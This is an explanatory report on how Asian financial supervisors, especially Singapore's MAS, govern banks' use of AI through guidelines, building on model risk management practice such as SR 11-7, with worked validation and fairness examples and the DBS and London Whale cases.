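# Financial supervisors in Asia as early de facto regulators of AI

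## Financial supervisors and how their guidance comes to govern AI

A financial supervisor is a public authority that licenses and inspects banks, insurers, brokers, fund managers, payment firms and other financial institutions, and can order changes or impose penalties. In Singapore, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) supervises all of these and is also the central bank; Hong Kong and India divide the work among several authorities. Since 2018, supervisors in Asia have been telling the firms they license how to manage artificial intelligence (AI). Most started before their governments had a general AI law, meaning one that applies across sectors, such as the EU AI Act or South Korea's AI Basic Act.

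Little of what these supervisors have issued on AI is law. Much of it is instead guidance that sets out supervisory expectations, the standards a supervisor uses to judge how well a firm manages its risks. How far this guidance governs a bank's use of AI depends on the supervisor's powers and whether it uses them.

In 2018 banks mostly used AI to score borrowers or flag suspicious payments. Supervisors now also have to deal with generative AI, which produces text, images or code and usually runs on a large general-purpose model. An AI agent plans steps and acts through software tools with limited human direction, for instance by querying a database or starting a payment. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Banks rarely build frontier models and mostly buy access from the few companies that do.

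### What a supervisor can do

Central banks and bank supervisors have agreed on an international benchmark for supervising banks, the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024). Supervisors' powers come from national statutes, but the benchmark gives a fair picture of what a supervisor in a major financial centre should be able to do.

Before a bank opens, the licensing authority examines its owners, business plan, internal controls and risk management, and whether its directors and senior managers have the expertise and integrity for the job. It can refuse the licence if they fall short. Once the bank is running, the supervisor has full access to its board, managers, staff and records, including records held by outside service providers. Inspectors visit the bank, analyse the reports it sends in, compare it with other banks, and put their findings to management.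 They then check whether the bank has acted on the findings, and take the matter to the board if it has not.

Under the Basel criteria, a supervisor can step in even if a bank has broken no law, provided it judges that the bank is engaging, or is likely to engage, in "unsafe or unsound practices". Its measures range from a written demand for corrective action, through limits on the bank's activities and a refusal to approve new ones, to financial penalties and the loss of the licence. It can also raise a single bank's capital requirement. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It costs a bank more than deposits do, so an extra requirement (a capital add-on) works rather like a fine that continues until the supervisor lifts it.

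Supervisors can sanction people as well as firms, by replacing managers, restricting their powers or barring them from the banking sector. This threat is stronger when everybody knows who is responsible for what, and Singapore's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct serve this purpose. MAS issued them to strengthen the individual accountability of senior managers, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *MAS issues guidelines to strengthen culture of responsibility and ethical behaviour* (2020). A manager who is personally accountable for a bank's AI has a personal reason to read the supervisor's guidance on it.

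### The ladder of instruments

MAS classifies its instruments by type and explains the legal force of each, in a text that the compliance website AML-CFT reproduces. Acts of Parliament, such as the Banking Act, rank highest. Subsidiary legislation fills in the detail of an Act and also has the force of law. Directions rank next, and MAS issues them under powers from the Acts. A direction to one firm is usually a "directive", and a direction to a class of firms is a "notice". Both are legally binding, and MAS can specify that a breach is a criminal offence.

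Guidelines fall just below that line. They set out principles or "best practice standards", and a firm that departs from them commits no offence and faces no civil penalty. Circulars are for information and have no legal effect. MAS also issues codes, which are not law either, but a breach of a code, unlike a breach of a guideline, can itself bring a private reprimand or public censure. The instruments below the line are therefore not strictly ranked by force.

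The distinction between notices and guidelines matters most, and outside assessors make the same distinction. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2020), which reviewed how Singapore limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower or group, relied on earlier findings that the relevant Act, regulations and notice were binding. It put guidelines among the instruments whose breach would not be a criminal offence.

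Information papers and industry handbooks recur in AI policy but do not appear in MAS's classification. An information paper reports what inspectors saw and which practices they thought good. MAS published one on AI in December 2024, and PwC's *FS Regulatory Updates* (2025) described firms as "encouraged" to refer to it. An industry handbook is even further from law, since firms write it themselves, with or without the supervisor's help. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* covers two that came out within days of each other in March 2026: a toolkit that MAS released after work with banks, insurers and capital market firms, and a handbook on generative AI from a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore. Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026) reported that MAS began similar joint work on agents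 in July.

Most of the main Asian instruments on AI in finance stand on the lower rungs.

| Date | Instrument | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2018 | Principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) | MAS | None; voluntary principles |
| Jan 2019 | Circular on reporting AI and machine learning systems | Securities and Exchange Board of India | Binding, under the securities statute |
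| Nov 2019 | High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Supervisory expectation |
| Aug 2024 | Circular on consumer protection and generative AI | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Supervisory expectation |
| Nov 2024 | Circular on generative AI language models | Securities and Futures Commission, Hong Kong | Supervisory expectation |
| Dec 2024 | Information paper on AI model risk management | MAS | None; good practice |
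| Aug 2025 | Report on responsible and ethical AI (FREE-AI) | Committee of the Reserve Bank of India | None; recommendations |
| Sept 2025 | AI risk management guidelines | Bank of Thailand | Supervisory expectation |
| Mar 2026 | AI Risk Management Toolkit | MAS with industry | None; voluntary |
| Mar 2026 | Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking | Association of Banks in Singapore | None; voluntary |
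| July 2026 | Safeguards for AI agents (joint project) | MAS with industry | None; voluntary |
| Oct 2026 | Guidelines on AI Risk Management | MAS | Supervisory expectation, from Oct 2027 |

Documents with the same name can have different legal force in different countries. A circular from MAS has no legal effect, but the Indian securities regulator issues circulars under a statutory power, and the firms it supervises must obey them.

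Supervisors can also move from guidance to binding rules. In Singapore, MAS already had guidelines on outsourcing when it proposed a binding notice on the subject in September 2014, and a Clifford Chance briefing lists further consultations in February 2019 and December 2020. MAS's guidance on AI has so far moved from voluntary principles to an information paper to a guideline. It may stop there, and if outsourcing is any indication, a move to binding rules could take most of a decade.

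### Why a guideline changes what firms do

Breaking a guideline is not an offence and carries no penalty of its own. However, MAS states, in an account that AML-CFT reproduces, that how well a firm observes the guidelines "may have an impact on MAS' overall risk assessment" of that firm. A firm that looks riskier can expect more attention from MAS, which uses its hard powers according to its view of risk. The guidelines therefore give MAS a standard for a judgment that can lead to a penalty.

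*Consequences of regulatory breach*, from the law firm Baker McKenzie's guide to the rules on cloud outsourcing, lists what MAS may do if it is not satisfied with how a firm observes the relevant guidelines. MAS may require additional measures to fix the deficiencies, and it may contact the firm's supervisors in other countries. It may also require the firm to alter or replace an outsourcing arrangement, or to bring the service back in-house. These examples concern outsourcing, but the same reasoning applies to other subjects, so a bank has little reason to expect gentler treatment over AI.

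The outages at DBS, Singapore's largest bank, show what can happen when a bank falls short of its supervisor's expectations, though the case did not involve AI. The bank's digital services failed widely on 29 March 2023 and again on 5 May, when its cash machines also failed. MAS imposed a further capital requirement on the bank the same day. In the statement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Imposes Further Additional Capital Requirement On DBS Bank* (2023), a deputy managing director of MAS said the bank had "fallen short of MAS' expectations" for reliable service.

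MAS penalised DBS by raising its capital requirement. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets for operational risk, a measure of their exposure to failures of systems, staff and processes. MAS had already made DBS multiply that figure by 1.5 after an outage in 2021, and now raised the multiplier to 1.8, so the bank needed 80% more capital against this risk than under the ordinary rules. MAS put the total addition at about S$1.6 billion. In November 2023 it also restricted the bank's non-essential IT changes and barred it from acquiring new business ventures for six months. MAS let that pause end in April 2024 but kept the multiplier, according to Singapore Law Watch's *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays*.

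The case is good evidence that MAS will impose consequences when a bank falls short of its expectations. It is weaker evidence of how MAS enforces guidelines alone, because banks in Singapore are also subject to a binding notice on technology risk. Millions of people also notice when a bank's app stops working, whereas a poorly tested AI model may cause harm slowly and out of sight. Detection would then depend on whether an inspector thinks to ask about the model.

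Lawyers and journalists write about MAS's AI guidelines almost as if they were law. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* described the 2025 draft as containing detailed controls that firms "must adopt", and predicted major compliance work. Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026) presented the final version as expectations that firms "must meet". MAS's own tone is milder. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) noted that firms may tailor their approach to their risk profile. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in stronger wording. But compliance officers read these briefings, and if they plan as if the guidelines were binding, the guidelines will have much of their effect without any enforcement.

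### When a supervisor is a de facto regulator

A de facto regulator is an authority whose demands govern conduct in practice though no law names it as the regulator of that subject. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) clearly meets the last part of this definition, since its powers come from statutes on banking, insurance and securities, not AI. It is harder to establish that its demands govern conduct. Influence alone is not enough, because any consultancy whose reports bankers read would then qualify. The authority has to demand something definite, and firms have to act differently because it can check on them and impose consequences if they don't comply.

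MAS's guidelines of October 2026 fit this well, provided that inspectors use them. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, written while the guidelines were still in draft, said MAS was increasingly likely to assess AI governance in routine inspections and in reviews of a single theme across many firms. This is still partly a forecast. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, reported that firms should meet one part of the expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028, so until those dates a firm criticised by an inspector can reply that it still has time.

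A voluntary handbook does not pass the test on its own. The Association of Banks in Singapore is a trade body and cannot inspect or punish its members. The MAS toolkit is a less clear case. A consortium of 24 firms and other bodies helped to develop it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, but the supervisor published it, and its main handbook is meant to help firms put the guidelines into practice. An inspector checking how a bank meets a broadly worded expectation will probably accept the handbook's method, and a bank that uses a different method then has to explain why it is as good. In that situation the handbook does shape conduct, but only because the guideline and the inspection back it.

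A speech does not by itself govern firms. On 18 November 2026, in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026), deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, announced three national "missions" for AI in finance, on financial crime, lending to small businesses, and safe transactions by agents. Some bankers may have shifted their budgets in response, but an inspector cannot hold a firm to a list of national priorities. When firms do act on a speech, it is usually because they expect a more definite instrument to follow, and that instrument governs them.

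### Why finance moved first

Banks used models to set prices, grant loans and measure risk long before generative AI, and supervisors already expected them to control those models. MAS extended this concern to AI when it issued its FEAT principles in 2018, about four years before the advances in generative AI that prompted its later work.

The inspectors were also already in place. In 2024 MAS reviewed how a number of banks managed the risks of their AI models, and it needed no new statute to do so. By contrast, an employer that screens job applicants with AI usually has no licence that could be revoked, and no official inspects its controls every year or two. A government that wanted to supervise such employers would first have to pass a law and hire staff. Finance is also concentrated, so a supervisor can know firms individually. In March 2019, according to the Basel Committee's assessors,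 126 institutions held a banking licence in Singapore, and three local groups accounted for 43% of the banking system's assets.

Guidance is quicker to produce than legislation. MAS opened its consultation on the AI guidelines on 13 November 2025, closed it on 31 January 2026 and issued the final text on 7 October, less than eleven months after it began. Parliament did not have to vote. The practical effect is slower, because firms then have one to two years to comply.

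Financial institutions also owed duties to their customers before they used AI. A bank that must treat borrowers fairly must still do so when a model makes the decision, so supervisors could present their first AI documents as explanations of existing obligations. This made the documents easier to issue and harder to object to. It also tied them to the purpose of financial supervision. The Basel Committee holds that the primary objective of bank supervision is the safety and soundness of banks and the banking system, and that any broader task must come second. Supervisors therefore treated AI as another source of risk to firms and their customers, and turned to the routine that banks already applied to their statistical models.

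## Model risk management: what banks already had to do

The best-known account of that routine is the guidance on model risk issued jointly on 4 April 2011 by the US central bank (the Federal Reserve) and the supervisor of national banks (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The OCC had already written about credit scoring in 1997 and about testing models in 2000, and the 2011 guidance widened the subject to the whole life of a model, from design to retirement. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was addressed to supervisors as well as banks, for use in assessing how a bank manages its models. The guidance was therefore a supervisory expectation, much like MAS's guidelines on AI.

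### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A scorecard that converts a borrower's income, debts and repayment history into a probability of default is a model, and so is a formula for pricing a derivative. The inputs may be partly expert judgement, but the output has to be quantitative. Software that drafts a letter to a customer would probably have fallen outside the definition, although the agencies added in a footnote that banks should also keep more qualitative methods under rigorous control.

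Model risk is the danger that a bank will make harmful decisions because a model's output is wrong or because somebody misuses it. Errors and misuse call for different remedies. A model may contain an error in its theory, data or computer code. A sound model may also do harm if somebody uses it for the wrong purpose. For example, if a bank builds a scorecard on salaried employees and later applies it to the self-employed, the calculations are still correct, but the bank has no good reason to trust the result.

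### The routine, step by step

Developers begin by stating clearly what the model is for. They explain the theory behind it, compare it with alternatives, and show that the data suit the purpose and reflect the bank's own customers or markets. They then test the model over a range of inputs, including extreme ones, to find where it stops working. The agencies wanted all of this documented in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, what it assumes and where its limits lie.

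The next step is validation, in which people who did not build the model, will not use it and have no stake in the result check that it works for its intended use. Developers may do some of the testing, provided an independent party reviews it critically and does further work. If the validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until they are fixed. The agencies divided validation into three parts.

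Validators first assess conceptual soundness, the quality of the model's design. They read the documentation, question the choice of variables and run a sensitivity analysis. In this analysis, they change the inputs slightly and check whether the outputs move by a plausible amount. If a small change in a borrower's income doubles the estimated risk of default, the model may be unstable.

The second part, ongoing monitoring, starts when the model goes into use. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that the bank's customers and products still resemble those the model was built for. They compare the model's estimates with those of another model or an outside data source. They also count overrides, when a loan officer or trader sets aside the model's answer. If overrides are frequent or regularly improve on the model's answers,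 the model probably needs revision.

Outcomes analysis, the third part, compares what the model predicted with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which makes this comparison over a period not used to build the model, because developers can nearly always make a model fit the data they already have. For forecasts that take years to check, the agencies suggested supplementing back-testing with early-warning measures.

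A bank should review each model at least once a year and validate any material change. It should also keep an inventory of all models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry records the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations. The inventory helps a bank see risks that validating models one at a time would miss, such as a dozen models depending on the same forecast of house prices.

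The board of directors is ultimately responsible for the framework, though it usually delegates running it to senior managers. These managers write the policies, assign competent staff and report significant model risk to the board. The work should be proportionate to the risk, so a small bank with a few simple models can do much less than a large one.

### Effective challenge and the three lines of defence

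The agencies called their guiding principle "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. It is weakened if a validator's bonus depends on the trading desk's profits, if the validator cannot follow the mathematics, or if nobody reads the validator's reports. The agencies also warned against relying on a model's users for criticism, since users rarely object to a result that favours them.

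Banks usually divide this work among three "lines of defence". The first is the business unit that owns a model, which answers for its development and use. The second is risk-control staff, who arrange independent validation, set limits and can restrict a model's use. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. In the 2011 guidance, the agencies did not use the phrase but assigned the roles in much the same way. They added that auditors should not repeat the validation, and that an auditor who has helped to validate models should not assess the framework as a whole.

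### A validation with numbers

Suppose a bank's scorecard gives each of 10,000 new borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank should expect 200 defaults, but it will rarely see exactly 200, so the validators need to know how far the count could vary by chance. If defaults are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 196, and the standard deviation is its square root, 14. If the model is correct, the count would fall between roughly 173 and 227 in about 95% of years.

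At the end of the year the bank counts 260 defaults, which is 60 more than expected, or 60 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3 standard deviations. If the scorecard were right and defaults were independent, a count this high would occur about once in 40,000 years, so the model fails the test.

The developers' best reply is that defaults are not independent. In a recession many borrowers lose their jobs at once, and even a weak correlation makes the number of defaults vary much more by chance. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is only 0.001, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9,999 × 0.001, or about 11. The standard deviation rises from 14 to about 46, so 260 defaults are only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast. The objection is fair, but the developers need evidence for it. If other lenders' default rates also jumped that year, a bad economy is a plausible explanation; otherwise, the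 fault more likely lies in the model or in the bank's choice of customers.

The agencies expected a bank in this position to find out whether the gap reflects a missing factor, some other error in the model's specification, or chance. The validators cannot tell from the total of 260 defaults, so they break it down. They may find that defaults ran about 30% above forecast in every score band. The scorecard then still ranks borrowers correctly, and the bank can recalibrate it by raising all the probabilities. Or they may find that 9,000 borrowers who applied at branches produced 180 defaults, exactly as predicted, while 1,000 who applied through a new app produced 80 instead of 20. Raising everyone's probability by 30% would then overcharge the branch customers and still undercharge the app customers, so the bank has to redevelop the model or stop using it for app applicants.

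Independent reviewers should examine whichever remedy the bank chooses. The bank should also run the old and new versions in parallel and compare both with actual results. The new version should normally do better before it replaces the old one. In the meantime, the bank should tell managers who rely on the scorecard that it failed, and it can restrict the scorecard's use or add a margin of caution to its estimates.

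### Four assumptions behind the routine

The scorecard is easy to validate because it meets four conditions, which the 2011 guidance mostly takes for granted. First, the model is fixed, so the version validators tested in January is the one that scores borrowers in June, unless someone changes it through an approved procedure. Second, it has a defined purpose, to estimate defaults within a year among a certain kind of borrower, so validators know what would count as failure. Third, the outcome it predicts can be observed, since each borrower either defaults or does not. Fourth, validators can inspect its internals, including the variables, weights, code and the data behind them.

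The agencies knew that banks could not always meet these conditions, and they offered substitutes. Access was the most obvious difficulty, because many banks buy models from vendors who keep the code secret. The agencies expected these banks to obtain the vendor's test results, rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models, and check the model against the bank's own outcomes. Where data were too scarce for back-testing, they expected banks to pay more attention to the model's limitations and report them to senior management. These substitutes work tolerably well when only one condition fails, but a general-purpose language model rented from an outside company can make all four hard to meet at once.

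### The London Whale

JPMorgan's trading losses of 2012 are a hard test of model risk management, because the faulty model met most of these conditions. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested surplus deposits, built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether companies default. Other traders nicknamed the London-based trader behind the positions the "London Whale". The bank lost about $6.2 billion on them.

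The office measured its risk with value-at-risk (VaR), here an estimate of the loss that its portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days. In January 2012 its VaR was above the limit. The bank then approved a new model that roughly halved the figure, which brought the office back under the limit and left it room to trade more.

JPMorgan's own task force, which reported in January 2013, traced part of the drop to a spreadsheet error. To measure how much a market rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rate that rises from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%. Because the sum is twice the average, every movement looked half as large as it was, and the task force concluded that the error had probably halved the model's estimate of volatility.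 The new model also used a different method from the old one, so the error may not explain the whole drop.

An internal model review group had approved the model. According to the task force, the group required only limited back-testing and did not analyse the results well enough. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. In May 2012 the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

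SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months when the bank approved the model, and in it the agencies had warned about most of what went wrong. They had described spreadsheets as especially prone to model risk and recommended testing an old and a revised model side by side against actual results. The main failure was therefore in applying the guidance. The reviewers were formally independent, but the business wanted the new model quickly and gained from a lower number, and effective challenge is meant to withstand that kind of pressure.

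The old model had correctly indicated that the office was taking too much risk, and the bank's managers responded by replacing it, so the case does not show that the routine is useless. The losses came from the positions themselves, not the spreadsheet. But the case does show that a bank can go through the steps of validation without getting its benefit, and that a supervisor who checks only whether a validation report exists may miss the problem. The bank could compare this model's forecasts with actual profits and losses every trading day. A weak review of a system whose errors are harder to observe could go unnoticed for much longer.

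### Where the rules stand now

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter, looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) limits the term "model" to "complex" quantitative methods, which excludes simple arithmetic and most rule-based software. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance drops the instruction to review every model at least once a year, and the agencies now judge validation by its rigour, regardless of the bank's organisational structure.

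The agencies also excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models, such as machine-learning scorecards, remain covered. Banks are supposed to use their own risk management to determine the right controls for the excluded systems. In a companion bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents.

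The guidance also has less legal force than before, because the agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of model risk amounts to a breach of law or an unsafe or unsound practice, so a bank cannot safely ignore model risk altogether. Even so, the American guidance now clearly has less force than MAS's guidelines.

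US examiners remain interested in AI. In June 2026 PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that they had begun to ask about it in routine examinations. On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence and does not imply ability beyond that of humans. In the framework, the OCC (2026) advised that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

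The framework brings back parts of model risk management for generative AI and agents, but it creates no supervisory expectations for banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stressed this limit and described some model risk management principles as possibly "instructive" for these systems. How often a bank tests the systems, and how independent the testers are, may depend on the use and on how quickly the system changes.

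In May 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect a year later. The statement, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), closely follows the American definition of a model from 2011 but allows the output to be qualitative, so a system that produces text could qualify. It sets out five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. Each bank is expected to assess itself against them at least once a year and to make a named senior manager responsible for the framework. The statement applies only to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it excludes insurers and the British branches of foreign banks.

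Canada's version is broader. *Guideline E-23* (2025), issued by the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), applies to all the country's federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. It defines a model as something that processes input data to "generate results", and it names AI and machine learning among the methods covered. The previous version covered only models that produce quantitative estimates, according to a summary by DWW. Banks must rate the risk of each model and may consider its level of autonomy, among other factors. In a letter on the final version, OSFI reported that firms had found its proposed twelve months of preparation too short and had asked for three years. It gave them until May 2027, no doubt partly because many had told it they had already started.

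| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011–2026) | SR 26-2 (US, from 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, from 2024) | E-23 (Canada, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Any result |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not named in the definition, but can fit it | Falls within AI methods |
| Main firms covered | Banks of all sizes, in proportion | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Banks with approved internal capital models | All federally regulated financial institutions |
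| Force | Supervisory expectation | No criticism for non-compliance | Supervisory expectation | Supervisory expectation |

An international bank may therefore have to treat the same language model as a model under the rules in Toronto, and probably in London, but not in New York. The simplest solution is to apply the strictest definition everywhere, but the bank would then have to validate many systems for which the old tests do not work well.

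### How the routine reached Asia

American guidance on model risk reached Asia partly through the banks themselves. American banks in Singapore and Hong Kong belong to groups that had to satisfy the Federal Reserve and the OCC, and a group has good reason to run one model policy and one model inventory worldwide. Asian banks with American offices encountered the guidance directly. In May 2011 the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco sent *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) to foreign bank offices in its district, the western United States. Staff who moved between banks took the practices with them. It is hard to say how much this mattered compared with formal rules, since banks rarely publish their internal model policies.

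The Basel capital rules gave banks a stronger reason to validate their models, because their capital requirements came to depend on the results. From the late 1990s the Basel Committee let banks calculate capital for trading risks with their own value-at-risk (VaR) models, if the supervisor approved. Banks had to compare the model with actual results over about 250 trading days. At the required 99% confidence level, losses should exceed VaR on two or three of those days. If losses exceeded it on ten or more, the supervisor would normally presume that the model was faulty and raise the bank's capital requirement.

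Basel II, the Committee's agreement of 2004, extended the idea to loans. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank with the supervisor's permission could use its own estimates of default to set its capital. A lower estimate generally meant less capital, so banks had an obvious incentive to underestimate defaults. The Committee therefore required them to validate their rating systems and to compare actual default rates with their estimates for each grade of borrower, essentially the test that the scorecard failed. Hong Kong brought in Basel II in 2007 and Singapore in 2008. By the time MAS and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority turned to AI, both had spent about a decade examining and approving banks' models.

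This experience varied across countries and firms. Most Indian banks continued to use the standard risk weights in the rules, so they had less need to defend their own models to a supervisor. The Reserve Bank of India has only more recently drafted general rules on model risk. Even in Singapore and Hong Kong, the Basel approvals covered only the larger banks' capital models, not chatbots or tools for screening job applicants. A small broker or payment firm may never have employed a model validator.

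## Expectations for every use of AI: Singapore

On 7 October 2026, MAS issued guidelines that cover all forms of AI at every financial institution it supervises. A small broker that has never employed a model validator now has to prepare for the same guidelines as DBS. MAS took eight years to reach this point, starting with a list of values, then working with firms to turn the values into tests, and then inspecting how banks controlled their AI.

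### The FEAT principles and the Veritas project

In November 2018 MAS published 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) for the use of AI and data analytics in decisions about financial products and services. It wrote them with an industry committee. Under the fairness principles, a firm should not systematically disadvantage a group of people unless it can justify the decision, and it should be able to justify using personal attributes such as age or sex. Under the ethics principles, decisions made with AI should meet at least the same standard as decisions made by people. A firm should also take responsibility for models it has bought, give customers a way to appeal, and explain on request how their data affected a decision.

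The difficulty is mostly with the word "justify". An insurer can cite accident records to charge young drivers more, and a bank can cite a district's default rate to reject more applicants from it, even if the district is mostly home to one ethnic group. Both have a statistical justification, but FEAT gave them no method for deciding whether it was good enough, and because the principles were voluntary, nobody was required to answer that question.

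MAS announced the Veritas project in November 2019 to supply the method. A consortium of banks, insurers and technology firms published a way of assessing fairness in January 2021, and tested it on credit scoring and marketing. A firm first states what its system is for, who might be harmed and what it means by fairness in that case. It then picks a measure that fits that definition and calculates it for each group.

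An invented example shows why the aim has to come first. A bank has 1,000 loan applicants from group A, of whom 900 would repay, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 800 would repay. It approves 810 of those who would repay in A and 640 in B. It also approves 30% of those who would default in each group, which is 30 people in A and 60 in B.

One possible measure compares approval rates among good borrowers, which are 810 ÷ 900 = 90% for A and 640 ÷ 800 = 80% for B, a gap of ten percentage points. Another compares approval rates among all applicants, which are 84% for A and 70% for B. If the bank improves its model and approves 90% of the good borrowers in B as well, the first gap disappears, but the second is still six points because more people in B would default. To close it, the bank would have to favour good borrowers in B over those in A, or lend to more people who will not repay. It cannot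 meet both aims without a drawback of this kind, so somebody has to choose between them.

In practice the calculation is harder because a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It may also have no data on the relevant attribute, such as ethnicity. Veritas let each firm decide how large a gap to tolerate. Even so, a firm that followed the method would have had a written aim and a number that an outsider could challenge.

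The consortium later extended the method to the other three values and released software to run the tests. When it issued the software's second version in June 2023, it also reported on seven firms that had tried to fit the method into their own governance. One of their lessons was that a firm should base the amount of governance for each AI use on its risk. MAS later built its guidelines around the same idea.

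### What MAS found in the banks

In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models, and published its observations that December in the information paper on AI model risk management. The review covered governance, the systems banks used to find and rate their AI, and how they developed, validated and deployed it.

The banks had mostly extended to AI what they already did for statistical models. They had set up forums of staff from functions such as risk, legal, technology and the business units, because no single department could see all the risks. They were building central inventories of their AI and rating each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how far the bank relied on it. They generally required independent validation before deploying higher-rated AI, while a review by the developers' peers could be enough for the rest. After deployment, they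 monitored the systems and controlled changes to them.

The banks' use of generative AI was at an earlier stage. They mainly used it to help staff with tasks such as summarising documents or searching internal policies, and were cautious about using it directly with customers. This limited the possible damage while they worked out how to test it. Some did extra testing on AI they bought from outside, to make up for what the supplier would not disclose.

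These findings are useful but favourable to the banks. MAS wrote the paper to share good practice and did not name the banks or publish a count of failings, so readers cannot tell how far the weakest bank fell short. The review also did not cover insurers, brokers or payment firms, which MAS would later hold to the same guidelines.

The paper also marked a change in MAS's focus. With FEAT, MAS had looked mainly at how decisions treat customers. By 2024 its inspectors were asking whether a bank knew where it used AI, who was responsible for it and who had checked it. A bank without this information has little chance of knowing how it treats customers, though having it doesn't guarantee fair treatment.

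### The guidelines, part by part

MAS's announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), shows that MAS drew on the review when it proposed the guidelines in November 2025. The draft set out expectations in four areas, and the final text of October 2026 keeps them. Digital Policy Alert lists which areas take effect on each of two dates.

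| Section | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Oversight by the board and senior management | 7 October 2027 |
| 4 | Risk management systems, policies and procedures, including identification, inventory and risk materiality | 7 October 2027 |
| 5 | Controls over the life cycle of AI | 7 October 2028 |
| 6 | Capability and capacity | 7 October 2028 |

The guidelines have a wider scope than any of the model risk rules in America, Britain or Canada, because they apply to payment firms and small fund managers as well as banks and insurers. They also cover generative AI and AI agents. The guidelines concern a firm's own use of AI. MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore formed a separate taskforce in July 2026 to address attacks by outsiders who use frontier models.

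MAS expects the board and senior management to oversee AI risks effectively, with clear accountabilities, and to set the firm's risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures (Tan, 2026, *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector*). Risk appetite is the amount of risk a firm is willing to take. For AI, it might be a rule that no system may refuse a claim without a person's approval, or a limit on how many customers a new tool may serve before the firm has reviewed it. According to *Consultation*, by the consultancy Waystone, the draft guidelines also included a duty to plan how staff report incidents upwards, and to review the framework periodically because AI risks change quickly.

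Section 4 begins with identifying the AI a firm uses. A broker with 40 employees might believe it has one AI system, a purchased program that flags suspicious trades. A proper search could find two more: a chat assistant that analysts use to draft research notes for clients, and a feature of the customer database that predicts which clients are about to leave. The database supplier added that feature in a software update, without anyone at the broker deciding to adopt it. By Waystone's account, the draft expressly included suppliers' tools, so the broker could not leave the feature out on the grounds that another company had built it.

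The broker enters all three in its AI inventory, with the owner, purpose and risk rating of each. It then assesses their risk materiality, meaning how much harm each could do, which determines how strict the controls must be. The chat assistant may well deserve more attention than the trade monitor, even though it is the cheapest of the three, because clients could lose money on a research note containing an invented figure.

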